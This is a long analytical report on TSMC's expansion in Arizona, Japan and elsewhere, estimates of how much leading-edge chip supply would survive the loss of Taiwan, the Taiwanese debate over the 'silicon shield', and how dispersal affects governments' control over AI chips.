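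Fab 1 seems to work about as well as TSMC's Taiwanese plants. Wei told investors in January that its yield was "almost equal to Taiwan". He had an interest in saying so, but the fab also earned NT$4.2 billion (about $140 million) in the second quarter of 2025, its second profitable quarter in a row, according to TrendForce. A fab this new would probably have lost money if its yield were poor.

TSMC does not publish the fab's output. In 2020 it planned for 20,000 wafers a month, and it may have gone higher since. Its revenue gives a rough idea of how that compares with the rest of the company. TSMC took in $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The 5nm family, which includes 4nm, brought in 33% of wafer revenue, 3nm brought in 30% and 2nm 3%. If 86% of all revenue came from wafers, and a wafer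 sold for $20,000 at 5nm, $25,000 at 3nm and $30,000 at 2nm, then TSMC sold about 570,000, 415,000 and 35,000 wafers at the three nodes that quarter, or about 340,000 a month in total.

On those assumptions, Arizona makes about 6% of TSMC's wafers at 5nm and below, or 9% if its output has risen to 30,000 a month. It makes none of the 3nm or 2nm wafers.

TSMC has said that about 30% of its capacity at 2nm and below will be in Arizona once the site is complete. It calls the completed site an independent "gigafab" cluster, which means at least 100,000 wafers a month, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. The 30% figure predates TSMC's July 2026 call, on which the company announced an expansion that should raise Arizona's share, but also said it was building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years,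 which should lower it.

### $265 billion or $365 billion?

TSMC's promised spending in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. At the ceremony on 4 December, Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion, and Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. Fox Business that day described the $365 billion as a potential total (Stimson, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, 2026).

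TSMC then explained that Wei had meant the $100 billion he announced in July. The company wrote in an email that its official investment "remains US$265 billion", according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House official still gave the total as $365 billion. TSMC's figure is the better one to use because the company would have to spend the money.

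TSMC has set no end date for its $265 billion Arizona investment either. An analyst asked in July whether the company would spend the new money over three years or five, and Wei answered that he had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace depended on the market. TSMC expects to invest $60–64 billion worldwide in 2026, and at that rate the Arizona total equals more than four years of its capital budget. If a third of that budget went to Arizona each year, the programme would take about 13 years. Reuters counts 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research centre in the programme, including the plants that already exist.

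### Packaging

TSMC has no advanced packaging plant open in Arizona, so wafers made at Fab 1 for Nvidia's AI processors are still flown to Taiwan for packaging. In peacetime the flights add little to the cost, because wafers are light and valuable, but if TSMC lost access to Taiwan, it could not finish the chips.

Amkor, the American packaging company, may be the first to reduce reliance on Taiwan for packaging. It began building a plant near Phoenix in October 2025 and planned to start production there in early 2028. TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona was still waiting for permits in January 2026. If it takes as long to build as a fab, it will open in 2028 or 2029.

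Competitors could also package TSMC's dies. Intel, which has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico, uses a method called EMIB that joins dies with small silicon bridges set into the base of the package. Analysts on TSMC's calls said that AI chip designers were considering EMIB. Wei welcomed this in July because TSMC's shortage of packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth. Packaging could therefore leave Taiwan sooner through TSMC's rivals than through TSMC, although each chip would first need a new package design and months of testing.

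### Japan and Germany

TSMC's other foreign plants add almost nothing at the leading edge so far. Its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, began volume production in late 2024, but it makes image sensors and other chips at 12nm and above. A joint venture in Dresden, Germany, will make chips of a similar generation for cars and industrial machines. These plants would help European and Japanese carmakers through a crisis in Taiwan, but they can't make AI processors.

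Kumamoto will matter more for AI after 2028. TSMC planned to use its second fab there for older nodes, but in 2026 it decided to make 3nm chips instead, with volume production due in 2028. The fab would be TSMC's first leading-edge plant outside Taiwan and the United States. TSMC made the change because AI customers wanted more 3nm chips than it could supply, and it is adding 3nm fabs in Tainan and Arizona for the same reason.

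### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

Three other companies have leading-edge fabs or are building them outside Taiwan. The announcement of a new node is weak evidence that a company can replace TSMC, because any chipmaker can announce one. A large order for AI chips is much better evidence, because the customer's product depends on the company delivering.

The best evidence of this kind comes from Samsung. It delayed its fab in Taylor, Texas, reportedly because it lacked customers. Then in July 2025, Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung that runs to the end of 2033, and Elon Musk said the Taylor fab would make Tesla's AI6 chip, designed mainly for cars and robots. The contract is worth about $2 billion a year, less than 2% of TSMC's 2025 revenue. Samsung also makes the LPU, a language-model processor that Nvidia gained through an acquisition. An analyst on TSMC's April call said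 this looked like Samsung's "first true inroads into AI". C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, replied that TSMC was already working with the customer on the next LPU, so Samsung may lose the business.

In autumn 2025, Intel began mass production in Arizona on its newest process, 18A, which it considers equivalent to 2nm. The first 18A products were Intel's own laptop and server processors. Trump has talked about Nvidia and Apple as possible partners for Intel's foundry business, and in July 2026 an analyst told Wei that several American companies were engaging with Samsung and Intel. Such talks can take years to lead to chip production. AI chip designers have shown clearer interest in Intel's packaging than in its wafers.

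Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy government backing, made its first 2nm transistors in Hokkaido in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. It has named AI chip designers such as Tenstorrent as partners. But the transistors are prototypes, still far from a profitable product, and Rapidus has never run a fab at volume.

A customer also cannot move a finished design from TSMC to one of these companies, because each foundry has its own rules for laying out circuits. Wei told investors that a designer needs two to three years to make full use of a new process and another one to two to increase production. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, Nvidia could not send its finished designs to Samsung, even if Samsung had spare machines. TSMC's Arizona fab could take 4nm designs much faster because it runs the same process.

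### What slows the move

TSMC can easily afford the higher costs of building abroad, which used to be the main objection to doing so. It now expects its foreign plants to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points in their early stages and by three to four later on. Three points of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 would be $1.2 billion, compared with an operating profit of about $24 billion that quarter. Cost is a bigger problem for Samsung's foundry business and Intel, which have far fewer customers.

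TSMC struggled at first to find workers. In July 2023 it postponed production at Fab 1 from 2024 to 2025, saying it lacked people with the skills to install the machines. With help from Taiwanese staff, production started shortly before the end of 2024. Each new fab should be easier because the site now has trained workers, and Wei said in April that experience had given him "much more confidence than last year". But the need for workers is also growing quickly. Reuters reports that Wei expects the site to create 18,000 jobs at TSMC, including for technicians and engineers, and 40,000 in construction.

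Permits and suppliers have caused more lasting trouble. In a talk at National Taiwan University in January 2025, Wei said that building in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, partly because every step needed a permit. He also said that some chemicals cost five times as much, and that TSMC was shipping sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucking it to Phoenix. If Taiwan were cut off, the Arizona fabs would need new sources for some supplies as well as for packaging. Chemical companies have been slow to build near Phoenix because one or two fabs do not use a plant's full output, though a site with six or more might.

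Water adds to the cost of TSMC's expansion in Phoenix but looks unlikely to stop it. Outsiders mention it more than any other obstacle because the city is in a desert. Fab 1 needs about 18 million litres a day but recycles around 65% of that. TSMC is building a treatment plant to raise the rate to 90%, which would cut the share of a fab's water that comes from the city from 35% to 10%. The same supply could then serve 3.5 times as many fabs.

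Shortages in Taiwan are pushing TSMC to expand abroad. Land for fabs is scarce, and when an analyst asked Wei about electricity for data centres, he said he worried "about the electricity in Taiwan first". TSMC's American customers also want more of their chips made in American fabs.

### How Taiwan keeps the newest processes

TSMC starts each new node in Taiwan because the engineers who develop the process work in Hsinchu and need to visit the production line constantly in its first year to fix problems. TSMC told investors that it reserves land in Taiwan for its newest node because of this "tight integration with R&D operations".

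The resulting delay abroad has been four to five years. The 5nm family entered volume production in Taiwan in 2020 and in Arizona in late 2024. 3nm followed in Taiwan in late 2022 and is due in Arizona in the second half of 2027. TSMC wants to shorten the delay for 2nm, which began production in Taiwan in late 2025. In October 2025, Wei said the company was preparing to upgrade to 2nm in Arizona sooner because of demand for AI, according to AZ Big Media's *TSMC revenue jumps 40.8%, looks to secure more land in Arizona*.

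Taiwan's government also has an "N−2" rule, which limits Taiwanese companies' foreign plants to technology at least two generations behind the newest in Taiwan. The government formerly allowed a gap of one generation. Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister at Taiwan's science council, described the stricter version in November 2025. Officials can enforce the rule because large investments abroad need their approval.

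How strict the rule is depends on what counts as a generation. Suppose Taiwan's newest process is A16 when 3nm production begins in Arizona in 2027. If A16 is its own generation, 3nm is two generations behind and the Arizona fab complies. But TSMC describes A16 as part of its 2nm family. On that definition, 3nm is only one generation behind, and the fab would break the rule until 1.4nm production begins in Taiwan in 2028. Similarly, TSMC could start 2nm production in Arizona in 2028 if A16 counts as a generation, but would otherwise have to wait for the process that follows 1.4nm.

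Taiwan's government could settle this either way, and it has little reason to start a dispute with Washington over a definition. After TSMC's July announcement, the cabinet said it respected companies' decisions to expand in the United States and also backed more fabs at home (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home*). The rule has probably affected TSMC's plans less than its engineers' need to be near the first production line. The rule would matter more if American pressure led TSMC to propose launching a new node in Arizona.

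Taiwan also restricts the transfer of chipmaking knowledge. A 2022 law allows up to 12 years in prison for passing core technologies to foreign powers, and the government's list of core technologies includes chipmaking at 14nm and below. In August 2025, prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees under the law over secrets of the 2nm process.

### Subsidies, tariffs and the 50–50 split

The United States began with subsidies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip plants, of which TSMC won $6.6 billion, Samsung $4.7 billion and Intel up to $7.9 billion. The government later gave Intel most of its award in exchange for about a tenth of the company's shares. TSMC's grant was about 10% of the $65 billion it then planned to spend in Arizona, but is 2.5% of the $265 billion it now plans to spend.

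A tax credit in the same law now matters more. It originally covered 25% of the cost of a chip plant and its machines, and Congress raised the rate to 35% in 2025. If $100 billion of TSMC's spending qualified, the credit would be worth $35 billion, more than five times the grant. Under the 2025 terms, companies had to begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify, which may help explain why TSMC started work on its fifth fab that December.

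Trump prefers tariffs to grants and has relied more on them. In August 2025 he threatened a 100% tariff on imported chips that would exempt companies building plants in the United States. In January 2026 he imposed a much narrower 25% tariff on some advanced AI chips, exempting those for American data centres.

The trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced that month cut the general US tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees. The deal also set a formula for the exemption from chip tariffs. While a Taiwanese company builds an American fab, it can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying them. Once the fab is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times.

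Suppose TSMC completes fabs in Arizona that make 100,000 wafers a month. It can then import chips from another 150,000 Taiwanese wafers a month tariff-free, for a total of 250,000, 40% of them made in the United States. To supply American customers with more, TSMC must pay the tariff or build more American fabs. In effect, the formula sets a target of making 40% of the chips it sells in America there. After the deal, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he aimed to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States.

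Earlier, in September 2025, Lutnick told the television network NewsNation that he had proposed a 50–50 split to Taiwan, with the United States making half of the chips it needs. Taiwan's vice premier and chief negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, said a few days later that her team had never discussed such a split and would not agree to it. In February 2026 she also rejected moving 40% of the supply chain, calling it impossible because the industry had taken decades to grow.

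The two governments were partly arguing about different quantities, since half of American demand is much less than half of Taiwan's output. American companies account for about three quarters of TSMC's revenue, so half of their orders would be about 38% of its production. Many of the chips they order go into phones and servers sold in other countries, so half of what Americans themselves use would be an even smaller share.

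U.S. policy and customer demand both help explain the move. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents TSMC's July promise as a result of the January deal. TSMC said the investment was meant to meet demand from American customers, and thanked the government for its support. TSMC's other decisions that year suggest demand was at least as important, because the company also sped up construction in Taiwan and chose to make 3nm chips in Japan, where American tariffs gave it no reason to build.

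### Forecasts of Taiwan's share

In the best-known forecast, made for the American chip industry in 2024, Varadarajan and colleagues expected Taiwan's share of capacity for logic chips under 10nm to fall from 69% in 2022 to 47% in 2032, and the American share to rise from zero to 28%.

Linear growth between those dates would put the United States at about 11% by 2026. The actual share may be close to that if Intel's fabs are counted, but much of Intel's capacity has never made chips for other companies. TSMC's American share is probably nearer 6%. The forecast also predates most of TSMC's Arizona plan and the company's large AI-driven expansion in Taiwan.

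Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, forecast a slower shift in January 2026. He expected Taiwan to have 85% of the two countries' combined production at 5nm and below in 2030 and 80% in 2036, with the United States making the rest. Kung wanted to reassure voters that the industry was staying, while the American forecasters wanted to show that subsidies would work. The forecasts also cover different nodes, and Kung's leaves out South Korea and Japan, so part of the gap between them comes from measuring different things.

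Kung's number for 2030 is plausible because Taiwan's output is growing too. Suppose TSMC now makes 320,000 wafers a month at these nodes in Taiwan and 20,000 in Arizona. If Arizona grew to 100,000 while Taiwan's output stayed the same, Arizona's share of the combined total would rise from 6% to 24%. If Taiwan's output also grew by half, Arizona's share would reach only 17%, even though its output had grown fivefold. Arizona would need to make 480,000 wafers a month to match Taiwan, which would take almost five gigafab clusters.

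### What would survive the loss of Taiwan?

The table at the end of this section shows the share of world or TSMC supply that would remain if every plant in Taiwan stopped. "Measured" means TSMC itself has reported the fact. The row for all companies assumes a straight line between the 2022 figure and the 2032 forecast by Varadarajan and colleagues. That row shows the most remaining capacity, but much of it belongs to Samsung and Intel, which could not take over TSMC's designs for years.

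The estimates for TSMC's wafers at 5nm and below assume that Arizona makes 50,000 a month in 2028, the output TSMC planned in 2022 for its first two fabs there, and 100,000 a month in 2030. They also assume that TSMC's total output at these nodes grows to 1.5–2 times its present level by 2028 and 2–2.5 times by 2030. The 3nm fab in Japan could add a few percentage points to the 2030 estimate.

AI developers could get more chips than these shares suggest, because governments could order the surviving fabs to make only AI chips. If AI now uses a third of TSMC's wafers at 5nm and below, the 6% to 9% made in Arizona would be 18% to 27% of what AI needs. The table assumes that AI will use half by 2028. For now, Arizona can make only 4nm designs such as Nvidia's Blackwell, and they would have to be packaged outside Taiwan, so few finished AI chips would appear in the first months, however many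 wafers Arizona made.

| Supply that would remain | December 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for logic under 10nm, all companies | 40% (estimated) | 44% (estimated) | 49% (estimated) |
| TSMC's wafers at 5nm and below | 6–9% (estimated) | 7–10% (estimated) | 12–15% (estimated) |
| TSMC's wafers at 2nm and below | 0% (measured) | Close to 0% (estimated) | Under 30% (estimated) |
| TSMC's wafers for AI, if surviving fabs made nothing else | 18–27% (estimated) | 14–20% (estimated) | 24–30% (estimated) |
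| TSMC's own advanced packaging | 0% (measured) | Close to 0% (estimated) | Enough for Arizona's wafers at best (estimated) |

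## Does building fabs abroad make Taiwan less safe?

Taiwan will probably keep most of TSMC's leading-edge fabs for at least another decade, but the company's move abroad is already one of the most bitterly disputed issues in Taiwanese politics. The government calls the American plants an extension of Taiwanese industry, while the opposition says building them gives away the main reason anyone would defend the island.

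### The fear of a hollowed-out shield

Hsu Yu-chen, a lawmaker from the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), said in September 2025 that Taiwan's concentrated, irreplaceable chip output gives other countries a reason to keep the peace, according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT lawmakers slam U.S. '50-50' chip idea after Lutnick comments* (2025). A day earlier, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had proposed splitting chip production 50–50. Hsu argued that if Washington forced TSMC to divide its most advanced production, other countries would have less reason to keep the peace and Taiwan would lose its bargaining power over its own security. In her view, Beijing would also see that it had less to fear from the United States if it attacked.

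Other opposition politicians have been blunter. The Taipei Times reported that Lin Pei-hsiang of the KMT called the January 2026 trade deal "a substantial hollowing out of our country", and that Ko Wen-je, former chair of the smaller Taiwan People's Party, called the American plants "selling Taiwan out to the United States". The two parties have proposed a bill to limit transfers of chip technology. Ma Ying-jeou, a former KMT president, had earlier accused the government of handing over TSMC as a "protection fee".

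Some Americans have talked as if the critics were right. In August 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, suggested that the United States should abandon Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's chips. Lutnick has said he wants the United States to become "self-sufficient" in chipmaking. President Trump has said of chipmakers, "They're leaving Taiwan", according to TaiwanPlus' *Trump Predicts US Will Return to Dominate Global Chip Production*. The Stimson Center warns that saying Taiwan's fate will not matter once enough production has moved could damage the island's security and its relations with Washington.

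### The case for building abroad

President Lai Ching-te first answers that American support never rested on chips. When AFP asked him in February 2026 why the United States would defend a Taiwan whose chips it did not need, he pointed to the Taiwan Relations Act and the Six Assurances, according to the Presidential Office's *President Lai interviewed by AFP* (2026). The 1979 act commits the United States to making defensive weapons available to Taiwan. The 1982 assurances include a promise not to set a date for ending arms sales to Taiwan. Both are older than TSMC, but neither obliges American forces to fight.

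This history is more reassuring under some presidents than others. Denny Roy of the East-West Center writes in Asia Times that earlier administrations saw Taiwan as essential to American leadership in Asia, so its chips were an extra reason to defend it. He doubts that Trump sees the island that way. Without the other reasons, Roy argues, chip supply is a separate problem that Washington might solve without defending Taiwan, for example by making the chips at home.

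Lai's government still treats chips as relevant to security. In the same interview, he said Taiwan would stay indispensable as long as it kept the research centres, the most advanced processes and the largest production capacity. After TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona in July 2026, the government said it would work to keep the most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). So the government and the KMT disagree mostly about how much production Taiwan can safely share with other countries.

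The government also argues that shared production ties the two countries together. Lai said in September 2026 that such links can provide mutual support during "geopolitical shifts", Focus Taiwan reported. Raymond Greene, who heads the unofficial American embassy in Taipei, called TSMC's July promise a sign of confidence in the relationship, according to Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026). The Arizona plants will need processes and engineers from Taiwan for years, so their workers and customers have a stake in the island's survival. Goldstein, who opposes fighting for Taiwan, fears the plants because they create that stake.

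American polls give this argument some support. The share of Americans in favour of sending troops to help Taiwan fight off an invasion rose from 36% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, and support for using the navy to break a blockade rose ten points to 47%, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. TSMC was expanding in Arizona at the time, but its plants there still made too few chips to reduce American dependence on Taiwan, so these polls can't show how opinion would change once they did.

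Lutnick goes further and argues that Taiwan is safer if America makes more of its own chips. In September 2025 he asked how the United States could get the chips to protect Taiwan if Taiwan made 95% of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open* describes the same worry, that the United States might be unable to fight a war over Taiwan because it lacked chips for its weapons. Roy replies that an F-35 fighter takes 18 months to build and a destroyer five years. A cut-off would delay new weapons but would not stop American forces from using the ones they had.

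Roy is right about the first months of a war, but Lutnick's argument works better for a blockade. An American president facing a deep recession could try to break the blockade, but could also press Taipei to accept Beijing's terms to get chips flowing again. Dependence gives the United States an interest in the fabs' output, and Taiwan could lose its self-government while the fabs kept running. If the United States had its own supply, Beijing could not use a chip shortage to rush Washington into such a settlement.

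Others think the hollowing-out argument exaggerates how much chipmaking is moving abroad. Riley Walters of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, expects demand to grow so fast that the new plants are not "going to replace Taiwan at all", according to Focus Taiwan's *Scholars, firms upbeat about Taiwan semiconductor sector despite opposition concerns* (2026). Michael Turton, a columnist for the Taipei Times, notes that TSMC planned to build or start ten plants in Taiwan in 2026. He also quotes Lien Hsien-ming, an economist who heads a Taipei research institute, as saying less than 15% of TSMC's advanced processes would be in the United States by 2029.

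Keeping all chip production in Taiwan would not necessarily preserve the shield either. Turton notes that the chip industry had 34,000 unfilled jobs in 2025 and that fewer students are graduating in science and engineering. Chuang and Wang reported in DIGITIMES that the deputy economy minister, Ho Chin-tsang, told legislators TSMC now needs foreign resources and talent to keep growing. If TSMC refused to build in America, Washington could give Intel and Samsung more money and tariff protection. America would then still need Taiwan less, and Taiwan would not have the ties that the Arizona plants create.

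### How the incentives change as production moves

**Full dependence** is close to the situation in December 2026. An attack would cut off China's own supplies from Taiwan and might draw in the United States, which would badly want the fabs back. It would also do the most harm to American AI, so a Chinese leader who mainly wanted to slow the United States down would gain the most by attacking now. Washington has its strongest economic reason to prevent an attack and to break a blockade while the fabs are intact, but also its strongest reason to end a crisis quickly, even on poor terms. A war would do the most damage at this level of dependence.

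**Partial dispersal** would begin once plants in America could make and package perhaps a fifth to a third of the leading-edge chips that American customers need. That would probably cover weapons and the most urgent AI work, but leave most phone makers and data centre builders short. The United States would still lose a great deal in a war over Taiwan, so its economic reason to intervene would shrink only a little. But it could endure a blockade of the island for longer, so China would gain less from a quarantine meant to frighten Washington into concessions. This may be the best arrangement for Taiwan, because the United States would still need it and would be harder to rush into a bad deal.

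**A United States able to do without Taiwan** would have enough fabs and packaging capacity at home or in friendly countries, and could develop new processes without engineers in Hsinchu. China could no longer cripple American AI by attacking Taiwan, so it would lose that motive to attack. The United States would also lose its chip-related motive to intervene, and Taiwan's protection would depend entirely on how much Washington cared about the island's location, its democracy and the trust of allies such as Japan. If China thought those interests were weak, it would have more reason to wait for this stage. But the United States could refuse to service captured fabs indefinitely, which would make its threat of an embargo more credible. A war would still do as much damage to Taiwan, although it would hurt the United States less.

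This last stage is a long way off if the economy minister's forecast for 2036 is right. Taiwan's government wants to keep the island from ever becoming dispensable.

If building fabs abroad lowers the chance of American intervention, it makes an attack more likely, but a second source of chips also reduces the loss an attack would cause. The expected loss is the chance of an attack multiplied by the loss if it happens, so dispersal can raise or lower it. The numbers below are invented for illustration. A loss of 100 is the loss under full dependence, and Taiwan's own loss stays at 100 in every case.

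| Stage | Chance the US would intervene | Chance of an attack in ten years | World's loss if attacked | World's expected loss | Taiwan's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dependence | 70% | 10% | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Partial dispersal | 60% | 12% | 85 | 10.2 | 12 |
| US able to do without Taiwan | 40% | 16% | 55 | 8.8 | 16 |

In this example the rest of the world ends up slightly better off and Taiwan much worse off. Part of the world's gain comes from a smaller chance that the United States and China fight each other, which means Taiwan is more likely to fight alone. If the chance of an attack in the last row rose above 18%, the rest of the world would also be worse off than under full dependence.

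If Lai is right that American support doesn't rest on chips, the chance of an attack could stay at 10% throughout. The world's expected loss would then fall to 5.5, while Taiwan's would stay at 10. The dispute between Lai and the KMT therefore depends largely on how much the chance of an attack changes as fabs open abroad, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

### Is the transition the most dangerous time?

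A state may attack now if it expects its position to get worse later. For this reason, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that China might act before TSMC's American plants can operate without Taiwan. Roy mentions a similar theory, that the race to build AI as capable as people could force Beijing to act, but he doubts that China would risk a war over technology.

To attack early for this reason, China's leaders would have to believe that the American plants will soon be good enough to survive without Taiwan. Construction schedules suggest this will take until well into the 2030s, which makes it a poor reason to hurry. They would also have to believe that a few years without new chips would make the United States lose its lead in AI permanently, or at least long enough to justify a war. And they would have to believe that the PLA could win soon, or that setting back American AI was worth a war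 even if the PLA lost.

Chinese leaders seem least able to believe that Taiwan will not become easier to take later. If building fabs abroad makes the United States less willing to fight, as the KMT fears, then China should wait until that happens. An early attack would make sense only if stopping American AI mattered more to Beijing than taking Taiwan with fewer losses. The Taipei Times reports that Amanda Hsiao and Bonnie Glaser, two specialists on China, argue in *Foreign Affairs* that Beijing currently expects unification to become easier and less damaging to China over time. If they are right, fabs abroad give China another reason to wait.

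The transition could also be dangerous because confidence in American support could fall much faster than American dependence on Taiwan. Politicians can declare that chipmaking is leaving Taiwan years before the new plants are running. Roy already sees signs that Washington may be drifting towards abandoning the island, including reports that Trump withheld a $400 million package of military aid while seeking a trade deal with China. Suppose Beijing judged the United States to be as unwilling to fight as in the table's last row, while the world still depended on Taiwan as much as in the middle row. The world's expected loss would be 0.16 × 85 = 13.6, higher than in any of the three stages. This risk comes mainly from what American leaders say and do, and they could reduce it without changing TSMC's building plans.

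### What the Taiwanese think

In a poll published in February 2025, 62.5% of respondents in Taiwan agreed that the chip industry would prompt the United States and other Western countries to intervene against a Chinese attack, the Taipei Times reported. In the same poll, 84.8% said the economy ministry should not let TSMC take its 2nm process to America if Trump pressed harder.

People are less united about building abroad in general. After TSMC promised an extra $100 billion in March 2025, one survey found 43.8% in favour of its American investment and 42.8% against, according to Taiwan News. A Global Views Research survey that month found that a majority thought making advanced chips in the United States weakened the shield, and more than 80% thought American pressure was behind the investment, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Taiwan's Growing Distrust of the United States*. Some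 people evidently support the plants despite thinking they carry a risk. Stanford APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security* also describes opinion as sharply polarised and reports that some respondents think the plants strengthen deterrence.

The difference between the 2nm result and the even split suggests that many voters will accept foreign fabs as long as the newest process stays in Taiwan, which is roughly the government's policy. TSMC is building a 2nm fab in Arizona, but by the time it opens, 2nm should no longer be Taiwan's newest process.

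Trust in the United States has fallen at the same time. The share of Taiwanese who consider it a credible country dropped from about 45% in 2021 to 34% in 2026, according to a survey reported by the Taipei Times. Brookings' *How partisan is Taiwan's security debate?* describes an April 2026 survey of 1,195 voters in which only 24% called the United States a trustworthy ally. About 35% thought it likely to help if China attacked, and 40% thought it unlikely. Views differed by party, with 67% of supporters of the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) expecting help and 63% of KMT supporters sceptical. The chip plants are one possible cause of the distrust. Another is Trump's tariffs, which 81.9% of respondents in an April 2025 poll called unreasonable.

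Distrust could make Taiwan less safe even if the plants did not. The German Marshall Fund cites research showing that people are more willing to fight when they expect outside help. If the Taiwanese stop expecting it, they may be less willing to pay for defence or to resist, and Beijing may be tempted to try a quarantine. Chinese state media encourage this pessimism. After the March 2025 announcement, a Chinese expert quoted in the Global Times said Taiwan should give up the illusion of courting America with investments and join the mainland's chip industry.

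### What could replace the shield?

A stronger military is the most direct substitute for the silicon shield. Simov (2025), in *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, argues that the shield is weakening as China makes more of its own chips and the United States draws production to itself. He recommends a "porcupine" defence of sea mines, small submarines and land-based missiles, which could sink an invasion fleet and hold out until help arrived. These weapons would protect Taiwan regardless of how important Washington considered its chips, although their value still depends partly on American arms sales.

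In November 2025 Lai proposed a special defence budget of $40 billion over eight years, including an air defence system called the T-Dome. He also wants total defence spending to reach 5% of GDP by 2030. By February 2026 the opposition, which controls the legislature, had blocked the special budget ten times. In May it passed a smaller budget of NT$780 billion (about $25 billion) that left out many of the components Lai wanted.

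The KMT has warned that Taiwan is losing its silicon shield, but it has also cut the defense budget meant to make up for the loss. The party hopes to lower the risk of war through closer relations with Beijing instead, and many of its voters doubt that weapons deter China. In the Brookings survey, 87% of DPP supporters but only 27% of KMT supporters backed Lai's budget. People who thought more defense spending would make an attack less likely were much more willing to pay for it.

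Larger fuel reserves would do the most to help Taiwan withstand a quarantine or blockade, the threats that porcupine weapons are least suited to counter. Taiwan has been slow to expand them. Under the 2026 trade agreement, it will buy $44.4 billion of American liquefied natural gas and crude oil, which makes it less dependent on the Persian Gulf. But the purchases would help little in a blockade without more tanks to store the gas. More storage would also let the fabs run longer, which would help preserve whatever protection the chips provide.

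New industries look like the weakest substitute. Taiwan wants to expand in AI, defence, drones, cybersecurity and communications, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). These could make its economy less dependent on chips, and drones would also be useful in a war. But many other countries make drones and software, so these industries are unlikely to give foreign governments the same reason to defend Taiwan that TSMC does.

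Liu suggests using technology to win more friends instead. Taiwan already runs a programme to share its expertise with the few countries that recognise it, and its main pilot project is a technology park in Paraguay. Liu thinks such projects can give more countries a stake in Taiwan's stability. Paraguay can speak up for Taiwan at the United Nations but can't break a blockade, so projects with Japan or the Philippines would probably do more for the island's safety.

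## Would control over AI chips survive if production left Taiwan or was lost?

New fabs abroad would affect control over AI chips as well as Taiwan's safety. Governments now steer the supply of these chips largely by telling TSMC whom it may serve. Whether they would keep that power if production spread to other countries or a war ended it depends on which kind of concentration the power relies on. Few firms can make the chips, few governments have legal authority over those firms, and the plants are in few places. People often treat these as one fact because all three are true of TSMC today, but a new TSMC fab in Arizona increases the number of sites and leaves the number of firms unchanged.

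### What control needs

Governments can keep chips from a buyer only if every foundry able to make them refuses the order. This is harder when there are more such firms, because the buyer has more suppliers to try, and when more governments are involved, because more officials have to agree on the refusal. The number of plants makes little difference, because a company takes its orders centrally. When TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, the ban covered all its fabs.

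Supply is at risk mainly because advanced chips are made at so few sites. An earthquake or a blockade affects one area, so a company with plants on two continents would lose only some of them. But its plants may still share a weakness, such as the Arizona fabs' reliance on engineers in Hsinchu.

The usual measure of market concentration adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, puts advanced packaging at 8,100, because TSMC has about 90% of the market. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174 and chip design software 2,030. The measure ignores where firms produce, so packaging would score 8,100 whether all of TSMC's plants were in Taiwan or half were in Arizona.

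The number of sites does matter for inspection, because every extra plant gives a dishonest owner another place to hide output. Cost is a weaker objection to having more sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes continuous monitoring of fabs with resident inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. If this cost $20 million a year per plant (an invented figure), twenty extra plants would add $400 million a year, less than 1% of what TSMC is investing in 2026.

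The effect on control depends on where production goes and who ends up running it. The table compares four possibilities.

| Case | Who could deny chips | Who would have to admit inspectors | What an agreement could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes half its chips in Arizona | The United States, with less need for Taiwan's help | Taiwan and the United States | Nearly everything it could use today |
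| Intel, Samsung and Rapidus win a large share | The United States and its allies, if they act together | Taiwan, the United States, South Korea and Japan | Most of it, if foundries share their customer checks |
| Taiwan's fabs stop | Governments that host the surviving fabs | The same governments, including China's | Mainly chips that already exist |
| China runs Taiwan's fabs | China, as long as foreign suppliers support the fabs | Mainly China | Whatever Beijing accepts |

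### If half of TSMC's chips came from Arizona

TSMC plans to put about 30% of its capacity at 2nm and below in Arizona, well short of an even split. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that only one fab there makes chips so far, and that the third is not due to receive its machines until September 2027.

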